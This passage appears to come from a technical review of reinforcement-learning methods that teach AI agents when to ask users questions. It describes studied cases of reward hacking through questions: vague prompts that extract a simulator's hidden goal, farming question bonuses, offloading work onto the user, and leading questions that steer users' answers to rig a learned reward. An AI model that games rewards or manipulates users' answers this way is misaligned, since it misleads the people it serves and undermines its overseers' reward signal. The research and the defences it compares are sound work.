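The closest evidence on penalties for asking comes from Gul and colleagues, whose models could query a search engine. The reward for a correct answer shrinks with each unnecessary search. An existing version of this reward led a 3-billion-parameter model to search exactly once for every question in Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, even when it could answer without searching.

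The penalty for unnecessary searches was mild. A search counted as unnecessary only if another attempt in the same group had found the right answer with fewer searches, and one extra search reduced the reward by only 10 per cent. The model was right 59 per cent of the time with a search, compared with 26 per cent for a model trained to answer without searching. Always searching was therefore far better than never searching, though worse than searching only when necessary.

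Their remedy has two parts. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tune the model on 1,000 examples in which a larger model used a randomly chosen number of searches, from none to two. This is meant to make the smaller model try different numbers of searches, so that reinforcement learning can compare the results. The examples do not reflect what the smaller model knows, and 35 per cent contain wrong answers. The second part is a harsher penalty, which in its strictest form gives no reward to an attempt that searches if any attempt in the group succeeded without searching.

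On Natural Questions, the model then answered 36 per cent of the questions without searching. It was right on 57 per cent of those and on 56 per cent of the rest, so it had learned fairly well which answers it knew. Overall accuracy fell only from 58.9 to 56.4 per cent. On HotPotQA, whose questions need several facts, accuracy rose from 44.8 to 53.3 per cent because the model also learned to search twice when necessary.

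Neither part was reliable alone. With the mild penalty, the fine-tuned model still searched for 99.8 per cent of Natural Questions. With the strictest penalty and no fine-tuning, the model collapsed the opposite way and never searched on HotPotQA or a third set of questions. Both parts together also produced a mixture of behaviours on HotPotQA in two other models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, which always searched once under the original method.

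These models can also abstain without being trained to. With the search engine removed and every search request counted as "I don't know", the strict version is right on 57 per cent of the Natural Questions items it answers. A method that trains a model specifically to abstain, using prior data on what the model knew, reached 56 per cent.

Then Gul and colleagues replaced the search engine with a perfect helper that returned the correct answer. Within 50 steps, every run collapsed into asking for help on every question, despite the fine-tuning and even under the strictest penalty. They explain that few unaided attempts succeed early in training, while asking earns a reward, so asking is an easy strategy to discover. The extended calculation also predicts this collapse when the responder is always right. Many simulated users are always right because they have the full task description and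 never misread a question. Giving them realistic errors would make training more faithful to real users and this collapse less likely.

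## Preventing collapse into never asking

Training can also produce an agent that never asks, even when an answer is worth several times the penalty for asking. This happened when Gul and colleagues applied their strictest search penalty to a model that started without examples of searching. Lowering the penalty helps only if the penalty is the cause, and some agents stop asking useful questions even when there is no penalty.

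### The price comes first

Suppose the assistant is 90 per cent sure a folder is harmless, and a right deletion earns 1 while a wrong one loses 5. A perfectly reliable answer from the user would raise the expected score by 0.5, so the assistant should ask if a question deducts only 0.1. But in nine episodes out of ten the user says "go ahead", and the question only lowers the score from 1 to 0.9. In the tenth, it prevents a loss of 5. In a longer task, this benefit appears only at the end, after many other steps that also affected the score.

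An agent early in training may not know how to use a reply. Suppose the assistant acts on one reply in ten and ignores the rest, deleting the folder anyway. If acting on a reply gains 0.5 on average, each question gains 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 penalty for asking, so training makes the assistant ask less. It then has fewer replies to practise on and may never learn to use them. Asking breaks even only when the assistant acts on a fifth of the replies, so a penalty that suits a fully trained agent can be too high early in training.

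Group normalisation makes this worse, even for an agent that uses answers perfectly. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight asks and the other seven delete the folder at once:

| | Score of the seven | Score of the one that asks | Its normalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless folder (90%) | 1 | 0.9 | −2.6 |
| Harmful folder (10%) | −5 | −0.1 | +2.6 |

The average push on asking is 0.9 × (−2.6) + 0.1 × 2.6 = −2.1, although asking raises the average score by 0.4. While questions are this rare, training discourages asking at any price above zero unless the answer changes the outcome more than half the time. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average push is +0.35, which correctly favours asking. *Act Wisely* (2026) derives a related distortion for models that use tools. If one normalised reward combines accuracy with the cost of tool calls, the strength of each signal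 depends on how much the other varies, so the paper optimises the two separately.

Experiments with tools show that a penalty can take effect quickly. In *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026), the number of tool calls fell rapidly during training, sometimes while accuracy got worse. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) found that a moderate penalty improved performance, but too large a penalty could restrict exploration and reduce accuracy. Its method weakens the penalty while the model is still mostly wrong, so the size of the penalty made little difference in the first 25 or so training steps. A designer can do the same for questions to people, starting the penalty near zero and raising it once answers improve the score.

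### Information self-locking

Removing the penalty for asking is not always enough. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents trained with a reward that depended only on the final result. The agents' questions did not become more informative, and they made poor use of the replies. The paper calls this information self-locking.

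It divides the agent's work into action selection, which is choosing what to ask, and belief tracking, which is updating its view of the task after the reply. If belief tracking is poor, a good question doesn't improve the result, so training doesn't reinforce it. If the questions are poor, the replies contain little information, and the agent gets no practice using it.

This happened in two of the test tasks, where the reward rose during training while the questions became no more informative and belief tracking improved only a little. In one task, the agent asks a simulated user to compare pairs of items and has to work out how much the user cares about each attribute. In the other, MediQ, it questions a simulated patient and has to pick the right answer to a medical question from a list.

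Zou and colleagues then kept the agent's questions fixed and had hand-written rules or a stronger model process the replies. Asking informative questions then correlated much more strongly with high rewards than when the agent processed the replies itself. The agent's weak belief tracking had obscured the value of its questions.

Replacing every reply from the MediQ patient with "Unknown" lowered the score from 41.25 to 30.5 before reinforcement learning, but only from 61 to 55.5 afterwards. The trained agent's score therefore depended less on what the patient said. A measure of how closely the agent kept to its initial judgement rose from 78.7 to 92.8.

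Their theory explains why such an agent is slow to recover. Let I be how much the agent's questions would raise an ideal reasoner's confidence in the true answer, and let C be how much of this kind of progress the agent itself makes. When both are low, one training update can improve them by at most about

- ηα·C for I;
- η(β₁·I + β₂·C) for C,

where η is the size of the update and α, β₁ and β₂ depend on the task. If C is a tenth as large, the limit on how fast the questions can improve is also a tenth as large. The proof assumes that the harm an agent does to its own beliefs doesn't depend on which question it asked, which may not hold if some replies are more confusing than others.

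The proposed remedy, AREW, labels individual steps, giving a question +1 if the reply contains new information and −1 if it doesn't. It uses these labels to adjust the advantage, the number that sets how strongly training reinforces each step. If an episode has two informative questions and three uninformative ones, AREW adds λ/2 to the advantage of each informative question and subtracts λ/3 from that of each uninformative one, where λ sets the strength of the adjustment. The adjustments add up to zero, so the agent gains nothing by simply asking more.

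AREW can label belief updates in the same way. After each reply the agent states its confidence in each possible answer, and the update gets +1 if confidence in the correct one has risen. This requires a training set with known answers. The table shows average scores for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters:

| Task | Final result only | Labels on questions | Labels on questions and updates |
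|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, two attributes per question | 24.0 | 46.0 | 49.3 |
| Preferences, three attributes per question | 18.3 | 32.0 | 80.3 |
| Troubleshooting, easy | 37.3 | 43.7 | 41.0 |
| Troubleshooting, hard | 21.3 | 36.0 | 42.3 |

Across two models and seven tasks, the labels improved 27 of 28 results, but the individual numbers are less certain. When Zou and colleagues reversed 10 per cent of the labels, the score fell from 80.3 to 40.0, but with 20 per cent reversed it was 65.0. With half reversed, which makes the labels pure noise, the score was still 12 points higher than training without labels. Some of the smaller gains in the table could therefore be due to chance.

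A locked agent may still talk to the user a lot. In a customer-service test, the simulated user could carry out some repairs and the agent had tools for others. When rewarded only for the final result, the agent increasingly told the user what to do and used its own tools less, so tasks that needed those tools remained hard. AREW raised the average reward from 0.20 to 0.50 over the same 70 training steps.

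AREW works by comparing steps within an episode, so it can't help an agent that has already stopped asking until something else gets the agent to ask again.

### Starting from examples

The usual way to prevent this collapse is a supervised warm-up, in which the model first learns to imitate example conversations that contain questions. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) used one for problems with a missing premise, where the model should ask for the premise, give a conditional answer or abstain. The warm-up made reinforcement learning faster and raised the final score for the same amount of training. With the warm-up alone, the model scored 22.8 on the paper's benchmark, compared with 51.7 after reinforcement learning.

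*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) explains that imitation falls short because it treats an unnecessary question and a wrong answer as equally bad departures from the example, so the model's decisions don't change with the penalty for asking. The paper therefore starts all its reinforcement learning from a warmed-up model.

Rewarding each useful question can keep an agent asking. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards the information gained from each question as well as the final answer, and *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) includes a condition in its training reward that blocks policies that never ask. The measure of information needs to be stable. If the model being trained also scores the information, the reward drifts as the model changes. A model that can't yet use replies might also score them all as worthless, which would again lead it to stop asking.

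### Charging only for repeated interruptions

Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, first tried the obvious approach, which is to maximise

R − wU,

where R is the task reward, U is the number of turns that involve the user and w is the price of each. They tried three values of w. The penalty could reduce the user's effort, but it also harmed task performance because the agents explored less, and no value improved the trade-off between the two.

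In these tasks, a turn involves the user only when the agent submits an answer for the user to check. Clarifying questions go to the environment and carry no penalty. The result therefore applies more to an agent that keeps asking "is this right?" than to one that asks "which do you want?".

The BAO method sets w to zero and begins with a warm-up on 80 to 199 examples per task. GPT-4o wrote these examples, which show an agent that tracks its hypotheses, revises them when evidence contradicts them, plans around the number of turns left and avoids vague or repeated questions. Reinforcement learning then applies a small penalty whenever two turns in a row involve the user, and a separate penalty if the agent fails because it used up its text allowance on thinking.

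In one test task, the model must discover a hidden formula by trying out numbers and then predict its output for a new case. In another, it must guess a hidden person or thing by asking yes-or-no questions. The results below are for a model with 4 billion parameters. UserRL is an earlier training method, and "user turns" is the share of turns that involved the user.

| Training | Formula: solved | Formula: user turns | Guessing: solved | Guessing: user turns |
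|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserRL | 52.6% | 37.6% | 65.9% | 42.5% |
| BAO's examples, no penalties | 71.8% | 37.6% | 56.1% | 52.9% |
| Penalties, without BAO's examples | 47.4% | 24.8% | 56.1% | 14.5% |
| Full BAO | 69.2% | 21.5% | 65.9% | 18.7% |

With the penalties but without the examples, the agent relied on the user less and solved fewer problems than UserRL did, a mild form of the collapse. With both, it solved at least as many problems as UserRL and involved the user about half as often. There was still a trade-off on the formula task, where raising the penalty for consecutive turns from 0.0005 to 0.005 lowered the share of user turns from 24.2 to 20.6 per cent and the share of problems solved from 73.1 to 66.7 per cent.

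This penalty can't push an agent towards never asking, as a penalty on every question can, because it never applies to the first request. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* also didn't penalize the easiest questions, and its penalty for harder questions was associated with a higher task score. Neither result shows that a small penalty on every question is harmless.

An agent could avoid BAO's penalty by putting a pointless action between two requests. In these tests the agent had at most 15 turns, so wasting a turn was a real loss, but an assistant with no such limit would need another safeguard. The penalty also applies whether or not the previous reply was useful. Designers who apply it to clarifying questions should probably exempt follow-ups that build on an informative answer.

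### Keeping the decision out of the reward

A designer can also train the agent to work alone and decide afterwards when it should call for help. *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Singi, He and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called HULA. When the robot is unsure how well the task will turn out, it defers by calling an expert and carrying out the expert's action.

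Like many reinforcement-learning agents, the robot learns Q, the average total reward that follows an action. HULA also learns M, the average of the square of that total. If the current step earns r and the later steps earn R′, discounted by γ, the square of the total is

(r + γR′)² = r² + 2γrR′ + γ²R′².

The agent can therefore update M from its estimates for the next step:

M ← r² + 2γr·Q′ + γ²·M′,

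where Q′ and M′ are the values for the best action in the next state. In practice, it moves its old estimate part of the way towards this figure. The variance of the total is M − Q², a relation that *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) had already used.

Suppose the robot is about to gain 10 with probability 0.9 or lose 10 with probability 0.1. Then Q is 8, M is 100 and the variance is 100 − 64 = 36. One step earlier, with a fixed penalty of 1 for moving and no discounting, Q is 7 and M is 1 − 16 + 100 = 85. The variance is still 85 − 49 = 36, which is correct because a fixed penalty adds no uncertainty. The update printed in the HULA paper omits the r in the middle term, which would give a variance of 68. Anyone who reuses the method should restore the r.

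Once in use, the robot calls the expert whenever the variance is at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more calls without retraining the robot.

Singi and colleagues compared HULA with agents that learned to call the expert as an ordinary action with a penalty. On two of the three maps, the floor was slippery, so the robot moved in a random direction on 55 per cent of steps, but the expert's moves never slipped. HULA made no calls to the expert during training, whereas training each penalty-based agent on these maps took about 70,000, far more than any person would answer.

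On a map with traps, the two methods did about equally well for the same number of calls. On a map with a risky shortcut, the penalty-based agent earned more reward. It headed for the shortcut because it had learned it could call for help there, while HULA had trained alone and took the safer way round. But none of the penalties produced an agent that could finish this map with two calls. Singi and colleagues suggest that a high penalty distorts the reward and interferes with learning the task. On the third map, where the robot could see only its immediate surroundings, HULA did better than the penalty-based agent when allowed more than two and up to eight calls.

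Variance is an imperfect measure of when help is useful, because it includes randomness that no answer can remove. If the office printer jams half the time, the result of a print job is highly uncertain, but asking the user about it won't help. This weakness didn't show up on HULA's slippery maps because calling the expert also stopped the slipping. Variance also fails when an agent is certain to fail, because it is then zero even though help may be most valuable.

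The method also takes the reward function as given. If a reward model always scores deleting old drafts at +10, the variance is zero, even when another model in the ensemble scores it at −40. When the agent is unsure what the user wants, the threshold should apply to the value of information instead. The rest of the design still works. Che and colleagues' confidence report keeps the decision out of the reward in the same way.

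### Giving the model the probabilities

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) leaves the decision to the model but gives it the probabilities it needs. In the paper's simplest test, one of several boxes contains a prize. The agent can either commit to a box or check one, which multiplies its eventual reward by γ. The best policy is to commit to the most likely box if its probability is above γ, and otherwise to check it. Even a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters could follow this policy when the probabilities were in its prompt.

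In realistic tasks, somebody has to estimate the probabilities first. For factual questions, Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was and corrected that stated confidence using the model's record on other questions. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029.

Another task was to write code that reads a data file whose format the model didn't know. The model could test one feature of the format at a time, or guess and run the code, and both reduced the reward. A small separate network estimated the likely format from the file's name. The average rewards were:

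| | Without estimates | With estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0.229 | 0.240 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.259 | 0.268 |

Reinforcement learning alone made the model run a test before its first attempt every time, however expensive tests were relative to running the code. This collapse into always checking is the opposite of never asking, but in both the agent does the same thing in every case. With the estimates, the model guessed more often when running the code was relatively cheap. This response to relative cost is their main benefit, since they added only about 3.5 per cent to the reward after reinforcement learning, less than reinforcement learning itself had added.

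None of these tests involved asking a person or being uncertain about the reward. An office assistant could receive the same kind of help, such as a note that the reward models give a 10 per cent chance that the user cares a lot about the drafts. This would give the model a reason to ask about those drafts at the start of training, before any reward had taught it to.

### What to log during training

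A low ask rate doesn't prove that training has failed, since the agent may already know what it needs. The designer can test this by forcing a question in a small random share of training episodes and comparing their scores with those of similar episodes without one. If forced questions raise the average score by more than the penalty for asking, the agent should be asking. If they don't, the designer can pass the same answers to a stronger model, as Zou and colleagues did, to see whether the answers are useless or the agent is failing to use them.

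| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt contains a question, even at the start | The agent never tries the action | Warm-up on examples that contain questions |
| Questions soon disappear while task success stays flat or falls | The price takes effect before the benefit | Start the price near zero and stop dividing by the group's standard deviation |
| Forced questions don't help, but a stronger model does well with the same replies | Weak belief tracking | Label the belief updates, or add examples that use answers well |
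| Reward rises but questions bring in no more new information | Self-locking | Label each question as informative or not |
| Requests to the user come several in a row | The agent has the user check its guesses instead of investigating | Charge for consecutive requests |
| The ask rate is the same at every price and level of confidence | A fixed habit | Supply probability estimates, or apply a threshold outside training |

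The logs should cover every update, starting with the first. Che and colleagues' smaller model stopped answering within ten training steps, and an ask action could disappear just as fast.

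## Preventing reward hacking through questions

An agent that asks questions can still gain reward from them without learning what the user wants. This is reward hacking, in which an agent scores well in a way the designer did not intend. An office assistant could do it in four ways:

- draw the hidden solution out of a simulated user who knows it;
- ask questions just to collect a bonus for asking;
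- get the user to do the work;
- if the user's answers also define the reward, ask in a way that produces answers that are easy to satisfy.

A price on questions is not enough, because each of these can gain more than the price takes away.

### Vague questions to a helpful user

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) used τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent looks up and changes orders or bookings. A language model plays a customer who has a detailed hidden goal but starts with a vague request. Deng and colleagues added a clarifier, a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model that reads the conversation after each tool call and either asks the customer one question or stays silent.

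They rewarded the clarifier for information gain. If G is a written statement of the customer's true goal, L its length in tokens, x the conversation so far, Q the question and A the reply, the reward is

R = (1/L) × [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)].

P(G | x) is the probability a language model assigns to the goal's text given x. The reward is positive if the reply makes the true goal more predictable, and zero if the clarifier stays silent.

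In one example, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for grey leather ones in a larger size and use a particular gift card. The average log-probability of the goal starts at −3.26 per token. When asked to confirm the exchange, she only repeats herself, and the average falls to −3.32, for a reward of about −0.05. When asked how she wants to pay, she gives the gift card's number, which raises the average to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65.

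In preliminary experiments, the simulated customer had instructions to reveal its information gradually. It treated questions such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" as a cue to reveal the next part of its goal. The clarifier quickly learned to ask such questions repeatedly. This earned a high reward in training but failed in more complex cases that needed a precise question.

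The formula allows this because it measures what the reply reveals, whether or not the question asked for it. If "Anything else?" and "How would you like to pay?" both get a reply containing the gift card's number, they earn about the same reward. The vague question also works in every conversation, so the clarifier can ask it without identifying what information is missing.

Deng and colleagues therefore trained the clarifier with a strict user simulator, which answers vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked" and gives task details only when the question is specific and relevant. If the clarifier outputs placeholder text instead of a question, the simulator replies "Who are you talking to?". Before training, designers can check for the same loophole with a script that only asks "Anything else?". If the script earns a high reward, the simulator reveals too much in response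 to vague questions.

### Rewarding questions that look good

Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier on retail tasks only, and tested it on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks with the original, more cooperative customer. They also tried two other rewards. One came from a language model that judged the quality and relevance of each question. The other used log P(G | x, Q, A) without subtracting the earlier log-probability. The table shows how often the agent completed the task:

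| Clarifier | Retail | Airline | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on the judge's scores | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained without the subtraction | 15.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

The judge's scores worked as well as information gain on retail tasks, but on airline tasks the agent did worse than it did with no clarifier. Deng and colleagues conclude that a judge's preferences don't capture how useful a question is for the task.

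The result is suggestive, but the difference between 14.3 and 8.0 per cent is only about three airline tasks per run. The row without the subtraction is another reason for caution. The clarifier's candidate questions all start from the same conversation, so log P(G | x) is the same for each of them, and the training method subtracts the group's average anyway. Leaving out log P(G | x) should therefore matter only if it changes the score for silence. If it doesn't, the 7-point gap on airline tasks is due to chance, and the judge's 6-point fall might be too.

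*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) provides similar evidence. It trained models to imitate human conversation and used a small language model as the judge. The models learned to raise their scores with tricks such as asking unnecessary clarifying questions. These tricks worked less well on a stronger judge.

In a broader test with five agents, the information-gain clarifier also raised the average success rate, from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent, while adding only 0.3 steps per task. The agent in the table had little room to improve, since it completed only 18 per cent of tasks even when the customer explained the whole goal at the start.

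### What information gain leaves out

The reward requires the true goal, which is available in a simulation but not with real users. A trained clarifier can still ask real users questions, but the designer can't compute a reward from those conversations to train it further. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this limit. It is a particular problem for agents that are unsure what people want, because somebody has to write down each simulated user's preferences before training starts.

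Information gain also differs from the value of information. Every token of the goal has the same weight, so a postcode can earn as much reward as the choice between a refund and an exchange. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the reply can still affect the decision. In one airline conversation, a customer wanted a cabin upgrade for up to $600, and it was unclear whether the limit applied to the upgrade or to the total cost. The agent bought the upgrade before the clarifier asked about the limit. The answer could still earn a reward by making the written goal more predictable.

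It also matters which model computes the probabilities. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* used a frozen copy of the model, then repeated the training using the model being trained instead. On questions about financial tables, the score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 0.795 to 0.607. The model asked for clarification on 23 per cent of ambiguous questions, down from 87 per cent.

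### Bonuses for asking

A flat bonus for every question is easy to exploit. If each question earns 0.1, an agent can collect 0.5 by asking five pointless ones. Rewarding information gain avoids this problem, because splitting one useful question into five doesn't increase the total information in the replies.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* combines information gain with a bonus that depends on whether the request is really ambiguous:

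| | Agent asks | Agent doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

The agent gets this bonus at most once per conversation. Without the bonus, the model asked a question in response to 17 per cent of ambiguous requests and 4 per cent of clear ones. With it, the figures were 87 and 26 per cent. Only about 16 per cent of requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so when the trained model asked a question, the request was already clear roughly six times in ten. The bonus also requires a label for every training request, and the agent will learn any mistakes in the labels.

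When trying to ask a question, the model sometimes wrote both the question and a plausible answer without waiting for the user, and sometimes only restated the request. The training reward includes a penalty of 0.3 for malformed questions.

A bonus can also be too rare to have an effect. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) rewarded agents for questions that repaired a misunderstanding. In one version, the question also had to recover a missing value. The bonus changed the training signal in only 2 to 7 per cent of groups of attempts and did not affect success on new tasks. To guard against agents that simply ask a lot of questions, designers can use a measure such as Ask-F1, which counts unnecessary questions as well as missed ones.

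### Measuring the effect on the next action

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, reward informative questions without using the true goal. They measure how much the reply changes what the agent does next. If a is the agent's next action, written as text with L tokens, h the conversation before the reply and o the reply, the reward is

r = (1/L) × [log P(a | h, o) − log P(a | h, "No information found.")].

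For example, if the reply doubles the probability of every token in the next action, the question earns log 2, or about 0.69.

An agent could exploit this by asking broad questions that produce long replies, because a long reply may change the next action without supplying anything the task requires. Kong and colleagues limit the problem with a gate, which multiplies the information reward's influence by

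g = 1/(1 + exp(s/T)),

where s is the standard deviation of the task rewards in a group of attempts and T controls how sharply the gate responds. If every attempt gets the same task reward, g is 0.5 and the information reward guides training. If some attempts do better than others, g falls and the task reward has more influence. In two of the three benchmarks T was 0.5, so with half the attempts scoring 1 and half scoring 0, g is still 0.27. In the third, T was 0.05 and the same spread brings g almost to zero.

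One test for reward hacking compared targeted questions, which ask for a specific item such as a customer number or reservation code, with generic ones such as "Could you tell me more?". It also compared targeted and generic questions whose responses were similar in length, so that length could not explain the difference.

| | With gate | Without gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the 10% of turns with the highest information reward | 58.8% | 32.3% |
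| Generic questions among those turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward for a targeted question | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average reward for a generic question | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Targeted minus generic, at similar response lengths | 0.319 | −0.055 |
| Turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

With the gate, targeted questions scored 0.156 higher than generic ones on average. The gap roughly doubled, to 0.319, after matching for length, so long responses had obscured part of the advantage. Without the gate, the advantage disappeared and conversations grew longer.

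The gate reduces the exploit but doesn't remove it, since generic questions still earned 0.203 on average. The formula also has a loophole that these figures don't cover. An agent could raise its reward by copying the user's reply into its next message, because the copied words would be very unlikely without the reply.

### Scoring the question before the reply

A designer can avoid overgenerous replies altogether by leaving the actual reply out of the reward. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, do this in a game where several agents each see part of a table of ratings and must find the option with the highest total. When an agent requests a rating, the software calculates how much a truthful answer would help the team. The reward is

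r = p × min(2, δ × I).

I is the total information gain in bits for everyone except the agent that would answer, counted as zero if negative. p is the probability that this agent gets another turn to speak. δ is 0.3 if the requester has already received a report of that rating, and 1 otherwise. If a truthful answer would raise the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for two agents, I is 2 bits. When p is 1, the request earns 2, or 0.6 if the requester has already received a report of that rating.

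An agent earns nothing for repeating a pending request. A request is invalid if the rating is already in the agent's own briefing or if no other agent has it, and an agent that makes an invalid request earns nothing and loses 0.10. An agent also loses 0.10 for ignoring a request it could answer.

Training improved the average scores of all three models on all seven unfamiliar collaboration tasks. In three of those tasks, the share of conversations in which agents went ahead without necessary clarification fell from 36.4 to 32.0 per cent. But the method works only where software has access to all the facts, and it doesn't penalise valid requests for the effort they require from the responder.

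### Getting the user to do the work

An assistant can still get the simulator to do its task by asking a specific question. If it asks "Which of these thirty folders should I delete?", a strict simulator may reply with the full list. Training can strongly encourage this, as it did with Gul and colleagues' models, which learned to ask a perfect helper for every answer.

Several training environments therefore limit what the simulated user can provide. In *SWEET-RL* (2025), the simulated user can see the reference code and explain it in words, but does not write code. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) sets different rules for each kind of task:

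- In mathematics, the user can say whether an answer is correct and point out a wrong step, but never reveals or hints at the answer.
- In coding, the user answers the question without pasting the specification or writing code.
- In writing, the user gives the minimum fact needed and does not dictate text.

*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) tells the simulated user not to reveal the true interpretation of the request and limits the number of questions. The limit matters because an agent can work around disclosure rules, for example by guessing repeatedly if the user says whether each answer is correct.

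Pricing questions by the user's effort also discourages this behaviour. *EAPO* (2025) instead has a model consult an expert often early in training and less as it improves, until it works alone. This suits skills the model can learn, but an assistant cannot learn from training what a new user wants done with an unfamiliar folder.

Strict rules can't cover every quirk of a simulated user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compared a simulated user whose wording was predictable with one whose wording varied more. The agent trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards sooner, but its real ability declined as it adapted to that user's habits. A designer should therefore vary the simulated user during training and test the agent with one not used in training.

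### When answers define the reward

A different problem arises when an agent treats the user's answers as defining its goal, because it can then gain by seeking answers that give it an easier one. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker earns 10 under the banker goal, while becoming a doctor earns 1 under the doctor goal, so the child gains by choosing the parent more likely to say banker.

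If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", asking the mother earns 10 and asking the father earns 1. The child learns nothing from the mother's answer and is choosing its own goal by choosing whom to ask. A penalty of 1 for asking the mother doesn't change the choice, because asking her still earns 9. The penalty would have to exceed 9 to make the child ask the father.

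Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that rule out different kinds of steering. A learning process is unriggable if the agent's behaviour can't change the average of the reward functions it might learn. The process in the example is riggable, because asking the mother always produces the banker goal and asking the father always produces the doctor goal. If each parent were instead equally likely to give either answer, the average would be the same whichever parent the child asked, and the process would be unriggable.

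An unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and it is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if its own side loses. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win, but the agent can now succeed by losing on purpose, which is much easier.

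The stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, meaning that answers only reveal facts that the agent's actions can't change. If μ stands for a possible world and h for everything the agent has seen, this requires

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function R in each world doesn't depend on what the agent does, although the agent's observations can change its beliefs about which world it is in. Learning from the parents meets this condition if they always agree, because asking either one reveals the same fact. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

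In a small grid world, Armstrong and colleagues showed that steering can also stop an agent from asking. The agent could ask either parent which of two goals to pursue, and both were certain to say "doctor". Until it asked, its reward was an equal mixture of the two goals. It avoided both parents and took the money, which earned an apparent reward of 4.9. Its true reward under the doctor goal was −0.1, compared with 0.9 for going straight to the stethoscope. Lowering the penalty for asking would not fix this, because the agent is avoiding the answer.

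### A leading question about old drafts

Suppose half of users want their old drafts deleted and half want them archived. Deleting earns a reward of 10 if the user's answer favours deletion, and archiving earns 1 if it favours archiving. Everyone answers a neutral question truthfully. If the assistant asks "Shall I clear out this clutter?", everyone who wants deletion says yes, but so do 80 per cent of those who want archiving.

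If training treats the answer as the user's true preference, the neutral question earns 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 on average. The leading question earns 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, so training favours it. For 40 per cent of users, the assistant then deletes drafts they wanted to keep.

An assistant that accounts for the effect of the wording doesn't gain this way. After a yes to the leading question, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.5/0.9, or about 56 per cent, that the user really wants deletion. After a no, the probability is zero. The average is 0.9 × 56 = 50 per cent, the same as before the question. The value-of-information calculation therefore gives no incentive to steer answers if the assistant's model of how users reply is correct, but it does if that model ignores the effect of wording.

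Armstrong and colleagues also propose a counterfactual remedy, which bases the reward on what the user would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. For the assistant, the reward could depend on how the user would have answered a neutral question before the assistant touched any files. Leading questions might still mislead the assistant, but they could not change the reward it is trying to learn.

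The designer would have to define the default precisely, and the assistant would have to estimate an answer that it may never observe. The approach also conflicts with human control. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, yet users need to be able to correct an assistant or change their minds.

### Comparing the defences

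The defences work on different parts of the problem, so a designer will usually need several of them:

| Defence | Exploit it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Strict simulator | Vague questions that draw out the hidden goal | Specific questions that hand over the work |
| Information gain about the true goal | Pointless questions asked for a flat bonus | Irrelevant details, late questions and overgenerous replies |
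| Bonus tied to ambiguity labels | Collecting a bonus on clear requests | Wrong labels and some unnecessary questions |
| InfoPO's reward with its gate | Much of the gain from generic questions | Copying replies, or replies that change the action without helping |
| Scoring a hypothetical truthful reply | Overgenerous replies, repeated requests and invalid requests | The responder's effort, and tasks where the facts are unknown |
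| Limits on what the user reveals | Getting the user to supply the solution | Repeated guessing and quirks of the simulator |
| Uninfluenceable reward learning | Steering answers towards an easier goal | Errors in the model of how users reply |

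## Testing when a trained agent asks

An agent that seems to behave well in training can still ask at the wrong times. Average reward doesn't reveal this, because it can rise even as the agent starts asking every time. The designer therefore has to test the agent separately after training, changing one thing at a time.

### The comparisons to run

The basic test runs the same tasks without the ask action, with it, and with all the missing information supplied at the start. Suppose the office assistant handles 50 per cent of folders correctly without questions, 65 per cent with them and 90 per cent with full information. Missing information then lowers its accuracy by 40 percentage points, and asking recovers 15 of those. The assistant still gets 10 per cent of folders wrong with full information, so changing the penalty for asking won't fix those errors.

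An agent may succeed more often simply because it asks many questions. To test whether its timing helps, the designer can compare it with software that asks the same number of questions at random moments. An agent can easily fail this test, since random handovers beat more sophisticated methods in several YRC-Bench environments.

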